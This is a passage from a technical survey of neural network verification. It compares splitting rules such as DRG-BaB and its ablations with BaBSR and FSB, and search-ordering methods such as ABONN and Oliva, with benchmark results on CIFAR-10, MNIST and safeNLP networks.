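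FGSM's low score is more surprising, because in its usual form, with a full step from the centre, it also tests a corner of the box. The two rules differ only in where the signs come from. This difference is easy to work out for the safeNLP networks, which have a single hidden layer according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. For an unstable neuron with range l to u, the zonotope uses a slope of u/(u − l), while the gradient at the centre uses 1 if the neuron is active there and 0 if not. A neuron in the first hidden layer is active at the centre exactly when u/(u − l) is above one half, so the gradient uses the zonotope's slopes rounded to 0 or 1. A neuron that is inactive at the centre but active in nearly half of its range therefore has almost half weight in the zonotope but no influence on FGSM's choice.

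However, FGSM is a weak attack, and the benchmark's designers had trained these networks to resist gradient attacks. SuperSimple's attack, which takes many gradient steps, later found every known violation on safeNLP. So the experiment shows that the zonotope's corner is a much better single guess than the centre or one gradient step, but it does not compare that corner with a full gradient search.

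In separate ablations on safeNLP, testing the centre instead of the zonotope's corner lost 445 of 621 violations, while turning off shrinking lost 77 of 652. The totals differ because the figures come from different versions of the tool, but the gap between the losses is far too large for that to explain. Changing the rule for choosing where to split mattered even less. The tool found 647 violations with a rule based on the network's gradient at the centre, five fewer than with its own rule. Koller and colleagues did not test centres with shrinking turned off, so it is unclear how much of the centre's score depended on the smaller boxes.

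## DRG-BaB (2026): using a failed candidate to decide where to split

DRG-BaB, by Li and colleagues, uses a spurious candidate to choose the next neuron to split, whereas most of the verifiers described so far discard the candidate once they have tested it. DRG-BaB is α,β-CROWN with a new splitting rule (DRG stands for "directional relaxation gap").

The idea comes from software verification, where it is called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR). A tool checks a simplified model of a program. If the model has a counterexample that the real program does not, the tool uses that counterexample to find which part of the simplification was too crude, and restores the missing detail. In DRG-BaB, the simplified model is the network with straight lines in place of its unstable ReLUs, and splitting a neuron restores its ReLU.

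### Scoring neurons at the candidate

For each subproblem, DRG-BaB computes the symbolic maximiser from the signs of the bound's coefficients, as DPNeurifyFV does, and runs the network on it. If the candidate is spurious, DRG-BaB compares each unstable neuron's true output at that input with the line that approximates it.

A little algebra, which the paper does not include, shows why this is a sensible place to look. α,β-CROWN builds its bound backwards from the output. It replaces a ReLU with its upper line if the neuron's coefficient in the bound on v is positive, and with its lower line if the coefficient is negative. At any given input, each replacement raises the bound by the size of the coefficient times the distance between the line and the ReLU. Before any neuron has been split, the relaxation gap at the candidate x̂ is therefore

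gap(x̂) = the sum of |aⱼ| × gapⱼ(x̂) over all unstable neurons j,

where aⱼ is neuron j's coefficient and gapⱼ its own relaxation gap. In Hjort and Rezine's network for the larger of two inputs, x + ReLU(y − x), the bound at the candidate (1, 1) is 1.5 and the true output is 1. The only neuron has a coefficient of 1 and a gap of 0.5, which accounts for the whole difference. Splitting it proves the property at once, although bisecting the input box never would.

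DRG-BaB uses the terms of this sum as scores, but only for neurons whose upper line is in use:

score of neuron j = |aⱼ| × (upper line − ReLU, both at the candidate) if aⱼ is positive, and 0 otherwise

It splits the neuron with the highest score. Li and colleagues call |aⱼ| the neuron's sensitivity.

DRG-BaB illustrates the score with two neurons of equal sensitivity. The first has inputs from −2 to 18 and an upper line of 0.9z + 1.8. Its input at the candidate is 8, where the line gives 9, a gap of 1.0. The second has inputs from −4 to 4 and an upper line of 0.5z + 2. Its input at the candidate is 0, where the line gives 2, a gap of 2.0. Splitting the second neuron therefore removes twice as much error, although a rule that preferred wide ranges would split the first.

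The example is a good argument against choosing by width, but a weaker one for using the candidate. The first neuron's gap can be at most 1.8, while the second's can reach 2, so a rule that compared the largest possible gaps would also split the second. Using the candidate would change the decision if, for instance, the second neuron's input there were 3, because its gap would then be only 0.5 and the first neuron would be the better choice.

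### Ignoring the lower lines

Li and colleagues leave out the lower lines because α,β-CROWN can already adjust their slopes to tighten the bound. The ends of the neuron's range determine the upper line, so only a split can improve it.

They compared this one-sided score with a two-sided score, which counts both kinds of line, on three convolutional CIFAR-10 networks (Base, Wide and Deep). On the instances that both versions solved, ignoring the lower lines cut the average number of branches (the parts the search creates) from 43,855 to 578 on Base, from 1,334 to 227 on Wide and from 976 to 9 on Deep. The one-sided score needed fewer branches on 124 instances, the two-sided score on one, and they tied on 167. The paper's own totals are lower because they leave out Base.

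The rule can still give no reason to split one neuron before another. In the earlier one-input example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), both neurons lower the output, so both enter the upper bound through their lower lines and score 0. The best slopes bring the bound down to 1, while f is 0 at either candidate the verifier might test near x = −1. All of the remaining error there comes from the lower lines, which the optimiser cannot improve further.

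### Why a corner of the box

Li and colleagues rejected a linear solver because the graphics processor would have to wait for it. They object to gradient attacks because a failed attack returns an input at which the network satisfies the property. The bound may be 0 or less there too, so the input need not expose any error that is preventing the proof. The symbolic maximiser, which is a corner of the box, always has a positive bound when the proof has failed. The verifier cannot discard the part until the bound at that corner falls to 0 or less.

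This objection applies to attacks on the real network. *CLEVEREST* (2022), by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, made attacks useful for refinement by running them on the simplified model instead. It builds on CEGAR-NN, which merges neurons into a smaller network whose outputs are never safer than the original's. CEGAR-NN calls a complete verifier, Marabou, to look for a counterexample in the smaller network, and separates some of the merged neurons if the counterexample is spurious. CLEVEREST first tries PGD on the smaller network, starting from the centre of the input box plus random noise, and calls Marabou only if the attack fails. DRG-BaB doesn't need such an attack, because concretisation already gives the exact maximum of a linear bound.

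On 90 safe instances with ACAS Xu networks and a three-hour limit per instance, CLEVEREST solved 62 and CEGAR-NN solved 41. Part of that lead comes from a bug that made Marabou give CEGAR-NN wrong answers about the merged networks on 28 instances. On the instances that both tools solved, CLEVEREST took 2,076 seconds on average and CEGAR-NN took 3,584. When Zhao and colleagues compared the two loops using the same method of merging neurons, the average speedup was 1.64 times on the safe instances and 29.5 times on 900 robustness checks, nearly all of them violated. An attack alone can settle a violated instance, but a safe one always needs at least one call to Marabou.

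### Corners outside the current part

As with OVAL and MN-BaB, the corner that DRG-BaB tests after a neuron split may lie outside the current part, though any violation it reveals in the original box still counts. This happens because β-CROWN uses weighted split constraints. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) prove in *Beta-CROWN* that, with the best weights and slopes, this method gives the same bound as a linear program with the split constraints, provided the neurons' ranges stay fixed. The two methods can still reach that bound at different inputs.

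The corner is also still a reasonable place to measure gaps, because the verifier has to bring the bound down over the whole box before it can discard the part. But the sum above is no longer exact. A neuron that the verifier has fixed as inactive may be active at a corner outside the part, and the scores of the unsplit neurons do not include the error this adds.

### Results against other splitting rules

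Li and colleagues compared DRG-BaB with two rules that don't use a candidate. BaBSR, which Bunel and colleagues developed, estimates from existing bounds how much each split would help. FSB uses such an estimate to shortlist neurons, computes the bounds that splitting each would give, and splits the one with the best bounds. The table gives the mean number of branches, with the median in brackets.

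| Network | BaBSR | DRG-BaB | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699 (1) | 8 (0) | 6 (0) |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533 (5) | 52,884 (4) | 19,768 (3) |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474 (52) | 48,757 (50) | 34,936 (32) |
| MNIST ConvBig | 911 (0) | 996 (0) | 651 (0) |

On the Deep network, DRG-BaB needed almost as few branches as FSB and was the fastest of the three, averaging 7.1 seconds against 9.8 for BaBSR and 10.3 for FSB. At least half of the instances there needed no splitting, so the difference in means comes from a minority of harder ones.

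On the Wide network, DRG-BaB averaged more branches and more time than BaBSR (30.9 seconds against 25.2), and it timed out on 4% of instances instead of 3%. It needed no more branches than BaBSR on 83% of instances, but a few instances with enormous searches raised its averages above BaBSR's.

On the MNIST network, DRG-BaB was slightly slower on average (9.6 seconds against 8.5). Li and colleagues attribute this to the time spent constructing the candidate and computing the gaps, though elsewhere they describe the candidate as needing no extra computation.

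### Measuring the gaps at the centre

An ablation study replaced one part of the score at a time. One version measured the gaps at the centre of the input box instead of at the symbolic maximiser. Another used each neuron's largest possible gap, which does not depend on any input. A third kept the candidate but took sensitivities from the real network's gradient.

| Version | Branches on Deep, mean (median) | Branches on Wide, mean (median) | Mean time on Wide (seconds) |
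|---|---|---|---|
| DRG-BaB | 8 (0) | 52,884 (4) | 30.9 |
| Gaps at the centre | 11 (0) | 79,847 (4) | 45.1 |
| Largest possible gaps | 11,385 (0) | 96,097 (3) | 55.2 |
| Gradient sensitivities | 310,939 (44) | 695,209 (984,787) | 398.0 |

Measuring from the centre instead of the corner raised the mean number of branches by about half on the Wide network and barely changed it on the Deep one. The medians did not change on either. Li and colleagues read the Wide result as evidence that candidates are better guides than the centre, but it may rest on very few instances. Their head-to-head counts imply about 100 instances per network, so the difference of 26,963 in the means adds up to about 2.7 million branches. The gradient version's median suggests that a run that reaches the time limit creates around a million branches. Three hard instances could therefore account for the whole difference,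 and two could account for DRG-BaB's deficit against BaBSR.

On the Deep network, the centre of the input box guided splitting almost as well as a new corner for each part of the problem, and about a thousand times better than using no point. This was true even though neuron splits do not move the centre, so the neurons' inputs there are the same in every part and only their upper lines change. The source of the sensitivities mattered far more than the choice between centre and corner. An inactive neuron has a gradient of zero, so the gradient version ignores it even if its upper line adds a large error to the bound.

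The study compares two places to measure gaps, but does not test which input is more likely to be a counterexample. It also does not report how many instances were violated or how often a corner violated the property.

### Choosing which part to search first

A verifier can also use bounds to decide the order in which it searches the parts. A plain branch-and-bound search takes them in the order they were created. If one part contains a counterexample and a thousand do not, the time to find it depends heavily on how early the search reaches that part.

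Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, present ABONN, which gives each unsettled part a score:

score = λ × (neurons split so far ÷ all neurons) + (1 − λ) × (upper bound on v ÷ highest upper bound)

A part scores minus infinity if the verifier has proved it, and plus infinity if it has a confirmed counterexample. For other parts, the first term raises the score of those with many splits. The reasoning is that a bound that is still positive after splitting has removed most of the relaxation error is more likely to reflect a real violation. The second term raises the score of parts where the bound allows a large violation. The default for λ is one half.

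With that setting, the first term has very little influence for large networks. The largest network in the tests has 6,756 neurons, so 20 extra splits raise a part's score by about 0.0015. A difference in bounds equal to 0.3% of the highest bound cancels this out. In practice, the order is close to that of ZoPE, which always takes the part with the highest upper bound first.

ABONN does not follow the score strictly, since a high bound may only mean a loose relaxation. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. Starting from the original problem, it moves down the tree of splits, choosing at each step between two branches. A branch's value is the best score below it plus a bonus of

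0.2 × √(2 ln N / n),

where N is the number of parts created so far under both branches and their parent, and n the number in this branch. The bonus is larger for branches that the search has neglected.

Oliva, by an overlapping group, uses the same score in a different search. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions, of which the greedy one always takes the unsettled part with the highest score. In the paper's small example, a split leaves two parts with upper bounds of 1.8 and 2 on the violation value. The plain search starts with the first, while Oliva starts with the second, finds a counterexample after one more split, and avoids bounding two other parts.

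The second version borrows from simulated annealing, an optimisation method that accepts bad moves often at first and rarely later. At each fork it picks a branch at random with probability

exp(−(difference between the two scores)/T),

and otherwise takes the better one. The temperature T starts at 1 and falls by 1% per round. If two branches score 0.5 and 0.4, the search chooses at random about 90% of the time at the start, but only 13% of the time after 300 rounds.

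Both tools test the input that the bounding method returns in each part, so neither changes how the verifier picks candidates. Searching the parts in a good order therefore helps only if that input is a real counterexample.

### Results on violated and safe instances

Both groups compared their tools with α,β-CROWN and with a plain search that used the same bounds and the same rule for choosing neurons. All tools had 1,000 seconds per instance on an eight-core processor, which puts α,β-CROWN at a disadvantage because its developers designed it for graphics processors. The table gives the number of instances solved.

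| Tests | Instances | Plain search | α,β-CROWN | New order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABONN, MNIST | 216 | 154 | 139 | 149 |
| ABONN, CIFAR-10 | 336 | 76 | 110 | 248 |
| Oliva, MNIST | 178 | 161 | 131 | 162 (greedy), 152 (annealing) |
| Oliva, CIFAR-10 | 512 | 115 | 176 | 377 (greedy), 358 (annealing) |

ABONN's largest speedups over the plain search were 15.2 times on MNIST and 24.7 times on CIFAR-10. Oliva's largest, on its 690 problems, were 25 times on MNIST and about 80 times on CIFAR-10, but its median speedup was about 2.2 times overall and between 1.0 and 1.2 times on the MNIST networks. On at least one MNIST instance, Oliva's greedy version was about 50 times slower than the plain search. Some of the largest speedups come from instances on which the plain search used most or all of its time. Zhang and colleagues also chose the size of each permitted change so that the plain search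 needed at least one split, which removed the instances that a first candidate would have settled.

In principle, the order in which a verifier examines the parts should matter only on violated instances. To prove a property, it has to settle every part, and if the rule for choosing neurons depends only on the current part, the verifier creates the same parts in any order. Oliva's results mostly fit this. On violated instances that both tools solved, the greedy version had a median speedup of about 2.5 on the Base network and 3 on the Deep one, and on safe instances it took about as long as the plain search. ABONN also found counterexamples faster, but on the Deep network it was faster on safe instances too, which surprised Fukuda and colleagues. They suspect that the new order caused the splitting rule to choose better neurons.

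Proofs may explain more of these gains than the theory allows. In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Oliva on 300 CIFAR-10 instances for the same three kinds of network and got 173 proofs and 27 counterexamples. If the original tests had a similar mix, counterexamples alone can't account for the jump from 115 solved instances to 377, and something other than the order must have helped.

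Across all 500 instances, including those from MNIST, Oliva found 44 counterexamples and completed 284 proofs, while α,β-CROWN found 7 counterexamples and completed 364 proofs. Seven is very few for a tool that found nearly every known violation at the 2026 competition. This may be partly because of the hardware and partly because α,β-CROWN ran without its usual opening attack.

Ren and colleagues also checked an assumption behind the score, that the upper bound falls as the verifier splits. α,β-CROWN does not guarantee this, because it chooses new slopes for each part. In their tests, between 96.6% and 99.9% of single splits left the bound no worse. Over whole sequences of splits, the share was at least 97% on four of the five networks, but only 72% on the larger MNIST network.

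A fixed order can also keep the search from ever reaching the part that contains a counterexample. On 34 violated instances, Zhang and colleagues ran the annealing version of Oliva several times with different random choices and compared it with ABONN, which always searches in the same order. On many of the harder instances, ABONN found nothing within the time limit while at least one of Oliva's runs succeeded. On one instance, they let ABONN continue past 1,000 seconds, and it still found no counterexample.
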